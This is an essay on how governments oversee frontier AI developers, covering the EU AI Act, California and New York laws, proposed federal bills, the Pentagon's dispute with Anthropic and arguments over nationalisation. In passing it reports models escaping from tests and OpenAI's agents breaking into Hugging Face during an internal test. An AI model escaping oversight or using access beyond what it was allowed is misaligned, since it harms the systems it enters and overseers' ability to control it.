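The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some during negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct, after the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied for lighter treatment. The binding rules survived, and the strictest apply only to the most powerful models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission could enforce them a year later, more than five years after its proposal, although legislators had chosen to phase in the Act over the last two years.

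Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the powers in the order in which the Commission's AI Office would normally use them:

1. Under Article 91 it can require a developer to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
2. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access can extend to the source code.
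3. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 per cent for ignoring a request for information, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3 per cent for that too, which Article 101 supports.

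The Act therefore lets the Commission investigate developers, stop them and punish them. Its power to stop them is the most limited. A developer needs no permission before releasing a model, and the Commission can take a model off the European market but has no express power to halt its training in California.

If a developer under scrutiny offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Act also lets the Commission make them legally binding and close the matter. The White House could not make the pledges of 2023 binding.

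### What it has done so far

Mätzler, who represents AI developers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

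In October Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. American officials in the same position could only have asked the companies to disclose more voluntarily.

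On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests, asking how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen explained the questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits what the Commission can learn through its legal right to information.

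Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since some read it as applying only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this reading. The doubt arises because the Act regulates what companies put on the market, whereas the American law of 1946 also covered what a person made or possessed.

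By early November Virkkunen was still describing a formal investigation as a possible next step, and fines could be years away. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings since 2023 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms, and fined three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). Christoph notes that the team enforcing that law had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases.

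Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. In July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027 or later. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes that delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

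### State laws in America

In August 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the law also creates a way to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. No official can order a company to withhold a model.

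In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law has no such ban, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million.

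Legislators cut even more from California's other law, SB 813. The original 2025 bill would have given developers immunity from some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. On 24 August 2026 legislators removed the commission and the state's duty to develop minimum safety standards, and clarified that no developer had to hire an auditor. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the changes. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, together with AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

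SB 813 has been reduced to a set of qualifications for independent auditors. These could still be useful, because the White House accord of September 2026 directed six companies to hire outside auditors without specifying who qualified.

| Law | Proposed | Enacted | Enforceable | Power to look | Power to stop | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 | Documents and access to models | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m |
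| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports | None | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports | None | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| California SB 813 | February 2025 | September 2026 | January 2027 | None over developers | None | None over developers |

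By June 2026 Illinois also had a frontier safety measure, SB 315. A draft federal bill proposed to absorb it along with California's and New York's measures.

California and New York both dropped the ban on dangerous releases but kept the duty to publish and report, with smaller penalties. Companies can accept a duty to describe their safety work, and many had already promised to do so. A rule that lets an official or a court keep a product off the market threatens a private owner much more. A state laboratory would lose no sales under the same rule, so ownership probably explains this part of the pattern.

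### Lobbying and election money

Ordinary lobbying worked on SB 813 and probably on the RAISE Act, though no one can prove that the companies' objections, rather than the governor's own doubts, decided either outcome. It failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto in May 2026.

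The AI industry has more recently begun spending on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

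The money did not produce a Congress hostile to regulation, and Wiener won a House seat in November. The spending could still have made some legislators more cautious before the election, but vote counts would not show that.

### Pressure for a single national rule

Technology companies that sell nationwide would prefer one light law to fifty state laws. Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law cancels state laws on the same subject, could give them that. The chief economist of CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The concern about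 the number of state laws is easier to believe, since the same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

Congress has so far refused to ban state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

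Colorado is one of two states that have since made concessions on AI regulation. In 2024 it passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The xAI suit is the clearest recent example of an owner challenging an AI law in court before it took effect.

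In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill went no further. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

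### Threats to leave

In May 2023, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom's office soon afterward counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies there. At a Washington panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, predicted that inconsistent rules might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

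Threats to leave are probably the weakest of the companies' tools. A company that moves its office out of California or Europe still has to follow the rules on products offered there, unless it gives up those customers too. OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as have Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more questions. A small state has more reason than the EU to worry about such threats, because a company can do without the customers there.

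### Companies that ask for regulation

Private AI developers have sometimes asked for binding rules. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, seven weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block unacceptably risky models.

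However, a company risks little by asking for regulation in general terms while no bill is close to passing, and these requests change with the political climate. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. The word "national" also matters, because a company can sincerely want federal rules and also want them to replace stricter state rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency.

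A company's support for a specific bill shows its willingness to be regulated better than general calls for regulation do. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, although the bill mostly required what Anthropic was already doing. The harder test will be whether any company backs a bill that would let an official stop its product.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll is weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models, because the question combined AI with data centres and voters also approved more than 40 local or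 state measures to restrict data centres.

The new majorities cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. Four proposals show how widely the possible laws differ.

| Proposal | What the government could inspect | What it could stop | Position in early December 2026 |
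|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Development, release or internal use, in an emergency | Introduced 23 July; its co-author is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports within 15 days | A running system, after certain incidents | Introduced 23 July; in a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | The model, its training and its safety tests, before release | Release, until the developer follows recommendations | Introduced 10 November; in two House committees |
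| National AI Charter | High-risk systems in government test facilities | Release without approval, and any running system | A framework, with no bill introduced |

The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under its strongest clause, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft behind the bill defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The clause covers internal use, where several of the 2026 incidents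 began, but a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might fall below the draft's threshold.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would give its powers to the Department of Homeland Security. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January.

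The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary 30-day review in Trump's June order compulsory and allow a 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk, developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline. Under the reactor licensing rules after 1954, by contrast, an owner who heard nothing from the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep waiting. The deadline would protect companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but it would also let models through unexamined whenever reviewers fell behind.

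The National AI Charter is the closest of the four to a reactor licence. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published it on 1 October. Congress would have to approve a charter for any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Unlike nationalisation, it would leave the companies in private hands. It has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

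The FRONTIER Act had the widest support of the four, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but the dispute over state laws may now split them. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Even if the House passes her version, the bill will need Republican votes in the Senate and the approval of a president who has opposed similar state laws.

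### Why Washington is late

Private ownership may be one reason Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, and California offers a rough test of that explanation. Many of the same companies are based there and could influence its legislators, yet the state passed SB 53 in less than nine months, or nineteen counting from SB 1047. Private ownership alone therefore cannot explain why Congress has taken longer, though it helps explain why California's law does not let the state block a model's release.

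Politics explains more of the difference. One party controls California's government, while the White House has opposed binding rules since January 2025 and discouraged them even in a Republican state. But Republicans have co-written three of the federal proposals, and nearly every senator voted against the ban on state laws. Supporters of regulation have also slowed federal legislation. When Trahan and Obernolte published their June draft, safety groups attacked it because it would have overridden state laws, and one group had already run advertisements on the subject in Trahan's home state.

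Members of Congress also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some bills would set up voluntary reporting of software flaws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. In 1946, legislators argued over who should control the bomb, but few doubted that it was dangerous. The incidents of 2026 have narrowed the disagreement about AI, since two of the four proposals appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, but none of the incidents has killed anyone.

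Ownership probably accounts for less than half of the federal delay. The president's opposition and the disagreement about risk account for more, though this estimate is uncertain because the causes overlap. The fight over pre-emption, which now threatens the most widely supported bill, exists largely because private companies sell one product in fifty states and want one set of rules. The administration has wanted the same thing, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its position comes from the companies and how much from its own belief that regulation would help China.

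## Proposals and powers for the state to take control of AI

The four federal proposals that members of Congress were discussing in late 2026 would all leave AI companies in private hands, including the one that resembles a reactor licence. But the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the energy secretary develop options for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities, "including potential nationalization", if such AI seemed likely to arise. The bill, by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would also have the secretary test advanced models.

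### Private ownership as a policy choice

Congress banned private ownership of power reactors in 1946 and allowed it in 1954. It has also transferred existing private work to the government. Ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed a law replacing the private companies that screened airline passengers with federal employees. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways under a wartime law. The government ran them until March 1920, while shareholders kept ownership and received a guaranteed income.

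Private ownership of frontier AI is a policy, though nobody formally adopted it. The companies built their models before Congress had considered who should own them, and reversing the policy becomes more expensive as they grow. By contrast, when Congress made airport security screening a federal job in 2001, it had almost nothing to buy, because the private screening companies owned little besides their contracts.

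A president could not nationalise the AI companies without Congress. In April 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he lacked the authority. The Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but he chose not to use it. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the power to control prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

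### The Defense Production Act and the reporting duty

The rest of the Act still gives presidents considerable power over private firms. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), a president can make companies put national defence orders ahead of other work, offer loans to expand production, and bring companies together in voluntary agreements. Companies that join one gain a defence against antitrust claims, which could matter to AI developers who fear that a joint slowdown would be illegal. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump used the provision for voluntary agreements in June 2026 to get weapons makers to cooperate on munitions.

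Presidents have also used the Act for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, infant formula, and gas and electricity for California. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow objects that both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI on 30 October 2023. The Act lets the government demand information from industry, and his executive order used that power to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reports had to cover the model's training, the protection of its weights and the results of its safety tests. In January 2024 the White House said that it had begun to compel these reports. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked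 the order on 20 January 2025.

Executive Order 14110 gave the federal government its first binding power to require information about frontier models. President Biden issued it eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, about as long as Congress took to pass the Atomic Energy Act after Hiroshima, and private ownership did not prevent it. But the order gave the government no power to stop a model, and it lasted less than fifteen months because a new president could revoke it on his own. Critics also doubted that the Defense Production Act, a law about military supply, could support routine safety reporting, and no court ruled on the question.

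The Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and let it lapse in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In mid-September, by which time the expiry date had moved to December, Trump said that existing laws were enough to control AI in an emergency. Experts quoted in Phillips's *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026) warned that nobody had tested those laws on frontier models.

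### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon had begun using the company's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and it signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that work without human involvement, but it would not accept the limits.

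In late February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use or lose the contract. Officials warned that they might label the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to gain wider authority over its products. AP reported that this could mean forcing the company to supply a model without its built-in safety limits. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. The two warnings were hard to reconcile, because the label implied that Claude was too unreliable for military suppliers to use, while invoking the Act implied that the military needed it.

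Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to apply the label. On 4 March he sent notices under two procurement laws. Contractors then had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their military work, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Other federal agencies could still use Claude because a California court had blocked a wider ban. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which officials usually reserve for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

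Because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation because it violated the company's right to free speech. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

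On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives were legally irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly and honestly.

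Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. CCIA, a trade association, worries in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk. That worry seems fair, because on the majority's reading any supplier that builds limits on use into its software could count as one.

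The dispute shows that the government has less control over a technology it does not own. The president decided how much plutonium General Electric made at Hanford, and the company had no say in what the armed forces did with the bombs. The Pentagon could not make Claude do anything. It could only stop buying the model and make its contractors stop using it in their military work. In late September it was still removing Claude from its own systems.

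The government had the power to punish the company and used it to remove safety limits. In this case the company was more cautious than the government, although advocates of state control usually assume that officials would be more cautious than companies.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

A US Commerce Department directive caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the directive covered only foreigners and did not order the general shutdown that followed, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026).

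The speed of the intervention was new. The government's letter arrived at 5.21 pm, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was withdrawing the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and said that any power to block models should follow a transparent process set out in statute.

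When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No American law requires a company to get such approval before releasing a model. But for eighteen days, the government had something close to an owner's power to halt a product, without buying a share of the company.

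### Shares, contracts and chips

A state has several options between regulating a company and owning it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, government contracts and control over computing power, and that by this definition it has already begun in AI. That is a loose use of the word, because a government with a small minority stake cannot decide what a company builds. These arrangements still give the state influence, each in a different way.

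Shares can give a government money or control, as two recent US deals show. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take just under 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already awarded. It promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a financial claim but little control. Two months earlier it had taken a single "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. That share pays no dividend, but it lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants.

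Most proposals for AI companies involve financial stakes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company so that citizens share in its profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, which could give it control if the shares carried votes. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans who support federal stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

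In November 2026 Trump also floated a federal stake in Nvidia, after pressing its board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a hostile opinion column by Horowitz, cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. If the report is right, officials considered using a military supply law to influence who ran a private company.

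Kalash worries most that a government that owns part of a company will hesitate to investigate or fine it. The AEC had a similar conflict when it promoted the industry it licensed. He suggests putting any stake in a separate public fund, with few or no voting rights and no link to the agencies that regulate or buy AI. This would remove most of the conflict, but the stake would not help the government make AI safer, since a passive shareholder cannot inspect a model or stop its release.

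A golden share would be more useful for that purpose. Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want shares that would let a government veto company decisions when public safety is at risk. Such a share would cost far less than buying the company, but officials would still need someone inside the company who could tell them when to use it.

Control of chips is the closest parallel to the AEC's old control of reactor fuel, because nobody can train a frontier model without large numbers of chips. The US government restricts exports of the most advanced chips, and in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford. A president could in principle use the Defense Production Act to give government orders for chips priority, leaving fewer for everyone else. No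 president is known to have done so for AI.

### The case for public ownership

Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, proposed in 2023 that the United States nationalise advanced AI, with the AEC as his model. If Congress followed the AEC's example closely, the government would own the weights and the data centres. A company such as OpenAI, rather than civil servants, might train the models and run the data centres under contract, as Monsanto ran the Clinton laboratory. The AEC's powers to inspect and to halt work came with its ownership of the property, so under this plan the government would not need a separate statute for each power.

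In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues that the state should own the most dangerous AI, as it owns the most dangerous nuclear material. He notes that some of the people building AI compare it to nuclear material, and that society doesn't allow private companies to own nuclear weapons or sell untested drugs. He doubts that AI companies can restrain themselves, because each believes that its restraint would benefit a less careful rival, and governments think the same way about China.

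He admits he has no tidy policy to offer. His one concrete idea, which he calls outlandish, is for the European Union to buy Anthropic, because the EU takes regulation seriously. US officials could probably block the sale on security grounds. Even if they allowed it, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on with the same incentives, so the purchase would not end the race that he gives as his reason for public ownership.

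Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given the idea some support. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Altman added that he didn't know and that it did not seem very likely. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought Altman did not want the government to take over the companies, at least for now. The remark is better evidence that Altman would consider the idea than that he would welcome it.

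Other advocates care less about accidents than about who holds power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, has urged Democrats to prepare to nationalise Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites carry much of Ukraine's military communications. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink for an attack on Russia's Black Sea fleet. Reich thinks such decisions belong to officials who answer for foreign policy (Keith, 2026, *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right*).

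The same principle would count against Anthropic. If Musk should not decide how Ukraine uses a satellite network, it is not obvious why Dario Amodei should decide how the Pentagon uses Claude. Even if Anthropic's limits were good, that would not be a reason to leave the choice to a company.

Kim proposes a milder precedent, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that David Lilienthal ran before he led the AEC. Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for the government's dam and factories on the Tennessee River and later created the TVA to develop them. A federal AI laboratory with its own computers could likewise operate alongside private companies without seizing any of them. It would train officials to understand frontier models but would have no authority over models built by others.

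### The case against

Adam Thierer makes the broadest case against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He argues that people discover which products and methods work through competition, and that if the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support and would do so for political reasons. He prefers to address AI's harms through general taxes and regulation.

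Nuclear history gives his argument some support, since American power reactors largely followed the navy's design. The argument is less persuasive to people mainly worried about catastrophe. Thierer counts slower innovation as a drawback of nationalisation, whereas Daalder would count it as a benefit if it applied to everyone. They disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is, which they cannot settle by discussing ownership.

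A more serious objection is that state ownership would remove a check on the government's power. Anthropic's two remaining limits covered surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. If the government had owned Claude, no company could have refused, and the public might not have heard about the disagreement. Kalash also warns that bad nationalisation could turn AI into a tool for surveillance or ideological control.

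Supporters of state control can reply that private companies also hold dangerous power and that voters can at least remove a government. This argument is strongest if independent courts and a well-informed legislature oversee the state's laboratories. A powerful congressional committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, yet people living downwind of Hanford waited decades to learn about the 1949 iodine release.

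Nationalisation might also drive away AI researchers. Many senior scientists left Los Alamos within months of the end of the war, and their successors still built the hydrogen bomb. But the scientists who left had no rival company or foreign laboratory to join that was nearly as advanced, as AI researchers do now. Many AI researchers are also foreign nationals who might not get a security clearance. The companies might slow down as well, though nobody knows by how much because no country has nationalised a leading AI developer.

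Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, warned that if Silicon Valley took away office jobs while refusing to work with the military, the government would nationalise its technology. Palantir sells software to the military, so he has an interest in the argument, but the events of 2026 suggest he was partly right about the effect of refusing.

### What a 1946-style act would have to take

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a developer to give the Energy Department, on request, a model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and no one could release a model without complying. The developer would keep all of these things, so the bill would give the government power to inspect a model and limited power to stop its release. An act modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would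 transfer ownership of them to the government and forbid anyone else to have them.

| What the act would cover | Who held it in 1946 | Who holds it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material | The government held nearly all the plutonium and enriched uranium | Companies hold the weights of closed models, and anyone may hold those of open ones |
| Plants | The government owned Hanford and Oak Ridge | Several companies own or rent the data centres, often with borrowed money |
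| Staff | Contractors' employees, already under wartime security rules | Employees who are free to resign, some of them foreign nationals |
| Knowledge | Mostly wartime secrets, with some private patents | Rival companies' trade secrets, and a large published literature |
| People to compensate | Mainly patent owners | Shareholders, lenders and landlords |

In 1946 Congress could define fissionable material by its physical properties, but an AI act would need a different test for which model weights it covered. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations. A fixed number quickly becomes outdated as engineers find ways to train models with less computation, so the bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, subject to Congress's approval. Taking possession of weights would be harder than defining them. Unlike a plutonium core, weights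 can be copied in hours, so officials who seized one copy would have to make sure that no others survived. Open models are already on computers all over the world, and a law that made possession a crime after sixty days, as the 1946 Act did for plutonium, would make many ordinary users offenders.

**Data centres.** Officials could seize data centres most easily, because they are large and cannot be moved. But many belong to cloud companies that also serve hospitals, banks and government departments. Data centres also carry heavy debts. Horowitz, who opposes any rescue of the industry, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 involving about $650 billion of debt and $300 billion of equity. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, owes about $50 billion. A government that took the buildings would have to take on the debts or leave lenders with losses.

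An act to take over AI companies could not force their engineers to work for the state, because the Constitution forbids forced labour. The Manhattan Project dealt with the same limit by leaving its engineers on their employers' payrolls, and a modern version would probably have to keep the AI companies as contractors. The companies could then bargain, as General Electric did when it agreed to run Hanford. The government would own the models but still depend on the companies' engineers to understand them.

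In 1984 the Supreme Court held, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property the government must pay for. An AI company's methods would probably qualify. The government would find it harder to impose secrecy on the scale of 1946, because thousands of researchers in many countries already publish on machine learning, whereas it had kept most nuclear research secret since early in the war. American courts also protect publication more strongly than they did in 1946.

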